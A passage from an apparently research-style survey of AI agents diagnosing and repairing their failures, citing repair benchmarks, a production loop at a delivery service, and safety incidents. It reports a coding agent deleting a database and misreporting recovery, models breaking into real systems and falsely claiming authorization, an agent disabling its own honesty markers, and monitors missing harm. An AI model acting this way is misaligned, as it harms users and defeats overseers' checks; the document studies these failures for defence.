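| DAAF | 80.7% | 62.7% | 3.2% |

The fresh copy, GPT-5.6 Luna, read the full trace and a description of every edit, but did little better than random choice, which would have found a working edit 37.4% of the time. Evidently, a model can understand a trace and still be unable to predict how the system will respond to a change.

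Without training on the effects of edits, the repair rate fell by 58 percentage points to 4.4%, below the rate for an unchanged rerun. The edits also left 24.7% of working tasks failing, but this may be ordinary variation rather than damage, since the published success rates imply that 26.9% of working tasks failed when the agent reran them unchanged. With DAAF, only 3.2% of working tasks failed. Its edits may have made these tasks more reliable, or the tasks it didn't edit may have kept their first result.

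### When the right diagnosis is not enough

*Fine-MFA* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents recovered when given the correct cause of a failure. The researchers collected 270 failed runs by agents that operate computers or act in simulated physical environments, and people labeled the earliest error that mattered in each. Five models then took over just before that error. They completed 30.9% of the tasks when told the step and type of error, and 31.9% when also given the supporting evidence and an account of how the error had spread. The best model completed 38.2%. Most runs failed even with a correct diagnosis, but the experiment can't show how much the diagnosis helped because it included no runs without one.

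In one task, an agent had to move a plum but had picked up a plate instead. GPT-5.6 Luna was told about this mistake but moved the plate again and stopped. In another, Qwen3.5-27B corrected the diagnosed error by going to a different table to fetch a can, but then put the can in a drawer instead of on the counter. Long tasks leave many chances for new mistakes like this. If an agent has 20 steps left and gets each right 95% of the time, it will finish without an error only 36% of the time, even after a perfect repair. Tyen and colleagues used reasoning problems in which much less work remained.

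AgentDebugX, an open-source debugging toolkit released in 2026, repaired 13 of 73 failed runs (17.8%) in one rerun. The repair rate may be low partly because the toolkit often doesn't find the failing step. When Yuan and colleagues tested it on Who&When, it found that step in 42.1% of short traces and 19.0% of long ones.

Agents also stop following good advice. In 173 reruns with AgentTether's diagnosis but no reminders, 99% of agents followed its instructions at the start. By the fifth tool call, 29% had broken at least one instruction, and by the thirteenth, about half had. AgentTether's reminders repeat the relevant correction when an agent departs from the instructions. On banking tasks, 13 runs succeeded only with the reminders, and three succeeded only without them.

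### Searching for a repair instead

In *Diagnosis Before Recovery*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) diagnose whole families of tasks rather than single runs. Their system, DARC, examines failures on practice tasks and labels each family with one main problem. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, agents often tried impossible actions. In AppWorld, they didn't know the right procedures, and in a test of extracting financial data, they gave answers in the wrong format. The diagnosis limits which repairs DARC may consider, and DARC then picks the short sequence of these repairs that works best on training tasks.

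DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 39.6% of 134 ALFWorld tasks without help and 38.8% when it received only an accurate diagnosis. With the full repair, it solved 90.3%. In this repair, a program ranks the possible actions by rules suited to the game and shows the model the best 12, with instructions for using them. The ranked list without the instructions added only 3.7 points.

A mismatched repair can also have almost no effect. On the financial tasks, the matching repair gave 94.5% accuracy and a general collection of advice gave 80.5%. A repair meant for another problem gave 37.8%, about the same as no repair.

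On ALFWorld, searching the complete library of repairs without a diagnosis was just as accurate as searching with one, so the diagnosis only made the search smaller. For example, with ten possible repairs, there are 10 + 90 + 720 = 820 sequences of up to three different repairs to compare. If a diagnosis rules out seven of the repairs, only 3 + 6 + 6 = 15 sequences remain.

But a search works only if the agent can reliably tell when a repair has succeeded. In AppWorld, DARC moves to the next repair only after the previous attempt has failed the benchmark's own check. Reflexion's early gains depended on a similar check. An agent handling a real customer's complaint usually has no such check, and it can't try hundreds of different refunds on that customer.

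### A repair loop in production

*CARE* describes a loop at Keeta, Meituan's food-delivery service, which handles customer complaints in seven markets. The company wanted to replace GPT-5.4 with its own smaller model, and to keep improving that model from its failures. An outside model, not the agent's own, does the diagnosis:

1. It looks for failures in finished conversations without seeing which model or version produced them. An independent reviewer must confirm each one, and an unhappy customer is not sufficient evidence.
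2. It assembles an evidence package. This contains the full trace, the tool results, the written procedure, the prompt, the tool definitions, any recent changes to them, the amount of training on similar situations, and the version of the inspector.
3. Where feasible, it replays the conversation with a different model, different instructions or different tools, changing one at a time.
4. It sends the failure to whoever can repair the cause, or records the cause as multiple or unknown and holds the case.

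| Named cause | Supporting evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The mistake recurs with valid tools and the same context | Create a training example |
| Procedure or prompt | The text is wrong, ambiguous or inconsistent | Rewrite it |
| Tool or harness | A call or result has the wrong format or goes to the wrong place | Repair the software |
| Inspection | Evidence doesn't support the verdict, or reviewers disagree | Adjust the inspector and discard the label |
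| Infrastructure | A timeout, missing file or failed write | Restore the service and draw no conclusion about quality |

In one conversation, a customer had paid for desserts from one shop, but the agent looked up an older order from a different shop. The customer corrected it, and the agent acknowledged the correction but displayed the old order again. The reviewer confirmed a failure, but the tool that identifies the customer's order had returned the old order each time, so the model may not have been the only cause. A replay could supply the right order to test whether the same model then handles the complaint properly. Another could keep the faulty result and test whether a different model detects the conflict. If both changes help, the company has reason to repair the tool and train the model.

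When several things go wrong, CARE assigns the failure based on the earliest problem. If that problem is a faulty tool, CARE sends the failure to the people who maintain the tool, even if the model also made mistakes later, because those mistakes were based on bad information.

When the model caused the failure, another model writes the smallest correction to the first wrong decision, and a separate check must approve it. The correction may use only what the agent could have known at the time, which keeps hindsight out of the training examples. For example, suppose a tool reported only that an order was "not picked up", and the agent told the customer that the food was still being prepared. The correction may remove this claim, but it may not add a delivery status that appeared later.

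After five rounds, the share of simulated conversations with a confirmed failure had fallen from 6.4% to 2.0%, compared with 4.6% for GPT-5.4. Customer satisfaction started 4.6 points below GPT-5.4's and ended 1.7 points above it, though the final difference could be due to chance. Engineers repaired the harness during the same months, so the gains can't all be credited to retraining. The company has not reported how often the loop identifies the right cause, and it didn't run a version without the diagnosis stage. The results therefore show that the whole process works, but not how much diagnosis contributes.

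### Repairs that break something else

A regression is a new failure in something that used to work. CARE's experiments produced a severe one, even though every training example came from a reviewed failure with an approved correction. The researchers trained the fourth updated model on 280 corrections in three ways. One trained it to imitate the corrections, and it began making tool calls without stopping. Another trained it to prefer each correction to the original mistake, and it learned to hand customers to a human immediately. Its pass rate on simulated cases then fell from 95.2% to 15.1%.

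The third method worked. A copy of the model receives the diagnosis and the correction. The model in training receives neither but learns to match the copy's word choices. The resulting model passed 94.1% of cases.

The model that handed everyone over also had a confirmed failure rate of only 1.9%, slightly better than the successful model's 2.0%, because it made so few decisions. CARE avoids this trap by averaging the pass rate with the share of conversations free of confirmed failures:

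score = (pass rate + 100 − failure rate) / 2

This average is 56.6 for the model that handed customers over and 96.1 for the successful one. A new version must score at least as high as the old one, then do well with real customers and get a person's approval. Because the score is an average, a new version can still regress in some ways. In 559 simulated cases, the successful model had 12 fewer confirmed failures than the previous version, but it also passed six fewer cases. A company might reject the new model if those six cases involved large refunds.

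### Fixing this run or preventing the next failure

A repair can rescue one task without making the next failure any less likely. The studies differ in which of these outcomes they test.

| Study | Tests the task that failed | Tests other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Jiao and colleagues, Doctor-RAG | Yes | No |
| Zhao and colleagues, AgentTether | Yes | No |
| Zhao and colleagues, Fine-MFA | Yes | No |
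| Yuan and colleagues, DAAF | Yes, in the main test | In one further experiment |
| Wang and colleagues, DARC | No | Yes |
| *CARE* | No | Yes, in simulations and with customers |

DAAF's place in the table reflects its main test, in which it chooses an edit after seeing a task fail and then tries that edit on the same task. It does this even though it learns from one set of tasks and is tested on another, and its edits could stay in the system permanently. The further experiment comes closer to prevention. The researchers used the training runs to select a change to the agent's instructions, then added it to DAAF's repairs across the new tasks. The share of failed tasks repaired rose from 62.7% to 81.5% (95% confidence interval for the gain, 11 to 27 points), with no sign of more regressions. With a change to the policy text that was expected to do harm, based on the training runs, the share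 repaired was 60.6%, and the share of working tasks that then failed rose from 3.2% to 8.6%.

DARC selects its repairs before it has access to the test tasks, so its gains show that a repair can prevent failures on new tasks of the same family. A repair tuned on one task can also work on another in the same family. One tuned on financial formulas gave 89.5% accuracy on financial tags, compared with 90.0% for one tuned on the tags themselves.

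CARE counts all confirmed failures together, so its falling total doesn't show whether the mistakes it diagnosed became rarer. To find out, a developer could build new tasks that contain the diagnosed trigger, as ProbeAgent does, then run the old and new versions of the agent several times on each task and count the mistakes. Running both versions on tasks without the trigger would also show whether the repair had broken anything.

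## Harm from wrong diagnoses and ways to limit it

A repair aimed at the wrong cause often does nothing, as with DARC's mismatched repairs. It can also remove a protection or leave in place a hazard that everyone now believes is gone. The table shows how this could happen to an agent that looks after a company's customer database. Its last column draws on three cases: Replit's coding agent, which deleted a user's database; Claude models that broke into real computer systems during security tests; and the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental agent that edits its own code.

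| What wrongly gets the blame | Likely response | Harm | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool | Work around it, for instance by writing to the database directly | The tool's checks no longer apply | Reasoned. Replit's agent wrongly wrote off a recovery tool, but the user tried it anyway |
| A safeguard | Remove it or ask for wider permissions | Nothing stops the next error | Documented in part. The Darwin Gödel Machine removed a check, but may not have blamed it for anything |
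| The instructions | Rewrite them without the inconvenient constraint | Later runs do what the constraint forbade | Reasoned. Claude models have argued constraints away during a task, which is a milder form |
| The agent itself, for a fault in its environment | Apologize, or add a reminder to be careful | The hazard stays for the next agent | Documented in part. Replit's agent blamed its own panic, but the company changed the environment |
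| One step or fault among several | Correct only that one | The underlying condition causes another failure | Documented in part. Anthropic at first mainly blamed a misconfiguration, then found that its models' conduct had contributed |

A case is "documented in part" if it includes the wrong diagnosis or the harmful change, but no proof that the diagnosis led to the change.

### The database that could be restored

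In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was building software with Replit's agent and had ordered a freeze on all code changes. SFist (2025) reports that the agent deleted his live database anyway and, by Lemkin's account, then fabricated reports and user data. In screenshots that Lemkin posted, the agent called this a "catastrophic failure of judgment" and wrote that it had "panicked".

The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database, according to his posts reproduced in the AI Incident Database. He tried a rollback, and it worked. The correct answer was available in a description of the feature, quoted by The Stack, according to which a rollback also reverses database changes.

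The agent's claim about the rollback was easy to test, and Lemkin would have lost recoverable data if he had believed it. Its claim that it panicked is hard to test and doesn't identify anything an engineer could fix. According to Fortune (2025), Replit's chief executive responded with changes to the environment: automatic separation of the development and live databases, better rollbacks, and a mode in which the agent can plan without touching live code. An agent with no access to the live database can't delete it, whatever state the agent is in. If the company had accepted the agent's explanation and only instructed it not to panic, the next agent would have had the same access.

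### An open connection and reckless models

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during security tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to model misconduct, because the models had regularly described the real internet as a simulation.

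In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident and withdrew this explanation. The company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. It still thinks the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet. But it also found that the models had explained away evidence that their surroundings were real and had recklessly pursued their tasks. The misconfiguration and the models' conduct both contributed to the incidents, and correcting only the misconfiguration would have left models that might behave the same way elsewhere. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a British government test. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, so an accidental connection can't explain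 that case.

Investigators got part of the new evidence by testing fresh copies of Mythos 5 on the most serious incident, in which the model had placed harmful software in a public repository. They showed the copies each tool result from that run, one at a time, and the copies classified 79% of the results as coming from real systems. During the run, the model's output had clearly identified the systems as real for only about 1% of its actions.

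This gap probably overstates the bias, since the investigators asked the copies a direct question, while the original model was busy with its task and had instructions describing a simulation. A better comparison comes from an internal research model that had spent part of its run testing whether the internet was real. It took 31% of the evidence from that period as a sign of a real system, while fresh copies took 66% that way. Judging evidence is a narrower task than naming the cause of a failure, but this is one of the few comparisons between a model in its original conversation and a fresh copy on a failure that nobody planted, and it fits the earlier findings of self-attribution bias.

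Models gave inconsistent answers when investigators questioned them in their original conversations. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real harm in 13% of answers, but in 27% when the question promised that the answer would stay private. Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, claimed in 75% of its answers to have authorization. When the investigators then asked who had granted it, the model conceded every time that it had none. A developer who asked only the first question would have reached a different diagnosis from one who also asked the second, although the second question may have led the model to its answer.

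### An agent that removed its own markers

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) tests a coding agent, has a model propose an improvement based on records of the agent's work, and lets the agent change its own code to make that improvement. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes an attempt to use the DGM to reduce false reports by the agent. In very long conversations, the agent's model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without calling the tool. In one example, it wrote that six tests had passed when it had run none.

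To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code insert markers whenever it really used a tool. A model that imitated the record of a tool call would copy the markers into its own text. A separate program looked for them there and scored each version of the agent out of 2.

In 150 rounds, one version scored 1.67 without cheating. Its ancestors had tried methods such as deleting a reported tool result when no tool had run. Another version reached a perfect 2.0 after two changes to the original agent. It had stopped inserting the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. Without the markers, the program could not detect invented results, and the model could go on inventing them.

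A developer who chose the version with the highest score would have chosen the one that disabled the check. The researchers had hidden the checking program from the agent, and they report that the agent cheated this way more often when they didn't hide it. But hiding the program wasn't enough, because the markers it relied on were in code the agent could edit. The damage to the check is the same whether the agent had blamed the markers for its low scores or had just found a change that raised them, and the edit alone doesn't show which happened.

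### False lessons that stay

In the experiments by Nakayashiki and by Lee and colleagues, each misleading text affected only one decision, but a false lesson in an agent's memory could affect every job that loads it.

The September assessment describes a run in which a mistaken belief grew stronger. Anthropic paused the record of Mythos 5's run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model had committed to its plan, about 88% of answers acknowledged that they might. By action 250, only about 15% did. The harness then condensed the conversation to free up space, and the share dropped to nearly zero. After a second condensation, it jumped to about 40%. This is only one run, and Anthropic doesn't explain the jump, but the changes suggest that a summary can strengthen or weaken a belief depending on what it keeps.

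The research model also kept notes for itself. In one case, when investigators challenged its theory of a simulated internet, it replied that it had no evidence for the theory and would correct that section of its notes. Without the challenge, the mistake could have stayed in the notes even after the original evidence was no longer in the conversation.

Keeping old versions makes a bad change easier to undo. The DGM stores every agent that can still edit code and can build on any of them. A simpler system that always modified the latest working agent did worse, because one poor change made later improvements harder. But undoing a change as soon as scores fall isn't always right. The ancestors of the DGM's best agent on one benchmark included two that scored lower than their parents. For an agent's memory, a reasonable equivalent would be to link each lesson to the run that produced it, so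 that a developer who later rejects the diagnosis can find and delete the lesson.

### Deliberately misleading diagnoses

An agent might also name a false cause on purpose, for example to get a restriction lifted. This is mostly a fear about future systems, and Anthropic warns that more capable models may be able to subvert their monitors. The observed cases are ambiguous. Replit's agent made false statements, but Lemkin's successful rollback doesn't show that the agent knew it would work. The DGM hid false reports by disobeying an instruction, which its paper classes as optimizing a score instead of solving the problem. In the four security incidents, Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence and no sign that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being dishonest. But Mythos 5 contradicted itself under questioning, so some of its answers can't have been honest reports of its beliefs. Anthropic's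 tool for translating activations into text also produced descriptions of a real environment at 44 of the 234 actions where the model had called it simulated. The company considers this weak evidence because the tool can invent things. Outsiders could also mislead a diagnosis. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) describes how contaminated test material could steer a self-improving agent's diagnosis toward a harmful lasting change.

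### What the diagnoser reads

A diagnoser with a fresh context avoids some of the failed agent's bias, but the agent's written reasoning can reintroduce it. Anthropic tested whether a monitor based on Claude Opus 4.8 would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor was a different model in a new context, yet it flagged only about 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. It flagged about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning.

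Removing the reasoning doesn't always help. In the research model's run, the same monitor raised no alarm from the tool calls and results alone. It reacted only because the model had identified the harm in its reasoning. An investigator could therefore request one diagnosis based only on actions and results and another that includes the reasoning, then examine where they disagree. This would cost roughly twice as much, and someone would have to settle the disagreements.

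Both diagnoses depend on an accurate record. The DGM case is good evidence that the software that runs a tool should record each call in a place where the agent has no permission to write. With such a log, Lemkin could have compared the agent's reports with what had actually happened in the database. However, protected logs take up storage and may hold customers' private data. They also preserve any mistaken reasoning by the agent.

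### Replay before a lasting change

In Anthropic's replays, investigators changed the text a model saw just before a harmful action, let the model continue, and counted how often it took the action. This let them distinguish between causes that looked alike in the traces.

| Model | Change to the text | Went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | None | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the internet is real | About 45% |
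| Mythos 5 | Plain statement that the system is on the public internet | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | None | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | Record showing an established business | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | Notice that access is not permitted | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | Operator's note prohibiting access | 0% |

The 0% for Mythos 5 covers only its original plan. In 22% of those continuations, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. For Opus 4.7, "went ahead" includes cases where it only read the company's public pages, which make up some of the remaining 23%.

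Opus 4.7 had already identified the company as real, so further evidence of realism made no difference. Its mistake was about authorization. For Mythos 5, signs of realism raised the share of continuations that mentioned a possibly real target from about 11% to 88%, but its actions stayed the same. A developer who assumed that both models had mistaken the internet for a simulation might have added more realistic clues to the environment, which would not have fixed either model's behavior.

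Replay also showed that the research model had stopped its attack by luck. It stopped when it recognized a real company's name, which looked like a safeguard working. But when investigators replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of continuations.

Another test measured how long a correction lasts. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when three of the model's own turns followed it. A single sentence in the prompt would therefore be a weak fix for an agent that takes almost 1,900 actions, as Mythos 5 did.

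The conditions in these replays differed from the original ones. All of the replays began partway through a run that already contained bad decisions, and in the longer ones another Claude model simulated the tool results. They are better evidence of which change made a difference than of how often a model would misbehave from a fresh start.

### Room for "unknown"

CARE can label a cause "unknown" and hold the case instead of forcing a repair. An agent in the middle of a task needs a similar option, because otherwise it may settle on whatever explanation allows it to continue.

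After its target machine shut down automatically at 24 hours, the research model went looking for it and ended up in an unrelated organization's system. Investigators replayed the run with an added instruction that let the model end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. In replays that started from the shutdown, the model quit within four turns every time. In replays that started later, when it was already debating whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns only 40% of the time, so the option works best early.

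In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 made the correct diagnosis and still caused harm. It concluded that it had accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to end the task. The command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's harness. The model tried to end the task seven more times during the run, but it also kept searching and broke into a third party's machine.

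An agent may report "unknown" as an excuse to stop looking for the cause. During Mythos 5's training, a classifier flagged between 1.7% and 3.4% of attempts for biased reasoning. In 18.6% of the flagged attempts, the model made up an excuse to give up, such as declaring a feasible task impossible. In another 10.5%, it explained away a failure, for example by calling a test failure it could not explain an "unrelated flake". Developers can reduce this risk by requiring an agent that reports "unknown" to list what it checked and what evidence is missing.

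Anthropic has faced this tradeoff in training. It developed tasks that reward a model for accepting that it can't proceed, but left them out of the final version of Mythos 5 because there was weak evidence that they made the model lazier, and employees found the version without them more usable. The company now considers the omission a mistake. In a later experiment, a version of the model trained on a wider range of such alignment tasks averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, compared with 4.1 for the final Mythos 5. Anthropic said it still could not find a single root cause for Mythos 5's behavior.

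### Regression tests

Chance variation between runs makes an agent's regression tests harder to interpret than those of ordinary software. Huo and colleagues point out that developers also have no accepted standard for how much of an agent's behavior tests should cover. The tests may not cover the protections that a bad self-fix is likely to damage. In open-source agent projects, only 7–8% of tests concern matters such as security, privacy and performance.

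Rare damage takes many runs to detect. If a repair causes a harmful action in a share p of runs, the chance that n test runs all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a problem occurs in 1% of runs, a test of 100 runs has a 37% chance of missing it. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 300 runs. Even at a 1% rate, a busy agent could perform the harmful action many times a day.

A developer can turn each past incident into a test. Anthropic's pre-release tests had never included a security exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signs of whether it was real, so the company built a simulated one. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. An automated tester was actively trying to provoke the models, so the rates in ordinary use should be much lower. The newer models acted harmfully only when they had concluded, correctly,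 that the environment was fake. A simulated test can't fully show what they would do if they reached the same conclusion about a real environment.

### Human approval

Human approval is most useful for changes to safeguards, permissions and logs, because a mistake there also weakens the defenses against later mistakes. Some systems, such as CARE, already require approval before a new version goes into use. The DGM evaluates its own changes without human intervention, in an isolated environment with strict time limits and a record of every change.

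There are too many transcripts for people to read them all. Anthropic's first search for incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a group that included the fourth incident. A broader search covered about 481 million. An automatic filter reduced these to 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. A person spending five minutes on each of those 9.2 million would need about 380 working years. Anthropic also relied on models to classify much of the evidence for its assessment, and acknowledges that people could not check every result. An outside investigation by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, is due to last at least eight weeks.

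Reviewers can read a proposed change much faster than the traces behind it, but the change's description can mislead them. In the DGM's code, a comment described removing the markers as a switch to a "structured format", which a hurried reviewer might have approved as tidying up. A safer rule is to require approval based on which parts of the system a change modifies, regardless of the reason the agent gives. Under this rule, someone who knows what the log is for would review any edit to the code that writes it.

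An automatic gate can reduce the number of requests that reach people. In one Claude Code mode, a classifier checks proposed actions, and Claude Code asks the user after three are blocked in a row. Anthropic calculated that the classifier would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's, perhaps because that run looked like an ordinary exercise. In a few replays, Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack after being blocked, while Mythos 5 often tried a slightly different route and was blocked again. An agent that treats a block as an obstacle may also propose removing the gate, so it should not be able to edit the gate.

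### Legal duties after a serious incident

*Article 73* of the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission publishes online, limits some changes to a high-risk AI system after a serious incident. Providers must report the incident within 15 days of learning of it, within ten days if someone has died, and within two days in certain cases, such as a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. They may send an incomplete report first. They must then investigate promptly, assess the risk and take corrective action.

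Under paragraph 6, a provider must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system "in a way which may affect any subsequent evaluation of the causes". According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the Commission's draft guidance treats this as a ban on making such changes during the investigation without telling the authorities.

Article 73 has applied since August 2, 2026, the Act's general application date, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. It has little practical effect so far because the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply yet. According to the European Commission, they apply from December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Under an amendment reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026),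 some reports go to the EU's AI Office instead of national authorities, mainly when one company developed both the model and the system built on it. The restriction on altering the system still applies to those companies.

Suppose a recruitment agent revises its memory every night, and a fault in the agent causes a serious incident. The next revision could delete the note that led to the fault before an investigator sees it. The rule is about investigations that alter a system, so it may not cover a routine revision. But an automatic self-fix usually combines a diagnosis with a change, so a cautious provider would assume that the rule covers it.

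The provider would need a way to suspend self-fixes as soon as it suspects a serious incident, and to preserve the model version, prompt, tools, memory and logs as they were. Engineers could then test repairs on a copy and keep the original for the authorities. But suspending self-fixes may leave a dangerous fault in place, so the provider might have to take the agent out of service, or inform the authorities at once and then repair it.

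An agent that edits itself within minutes of every failure may have changed before anyone at the company knows that the failure was serious. To keep the version that failed, the provider can save a complete copy of the agent before each self-fix, as the DGM's archive does for its code.
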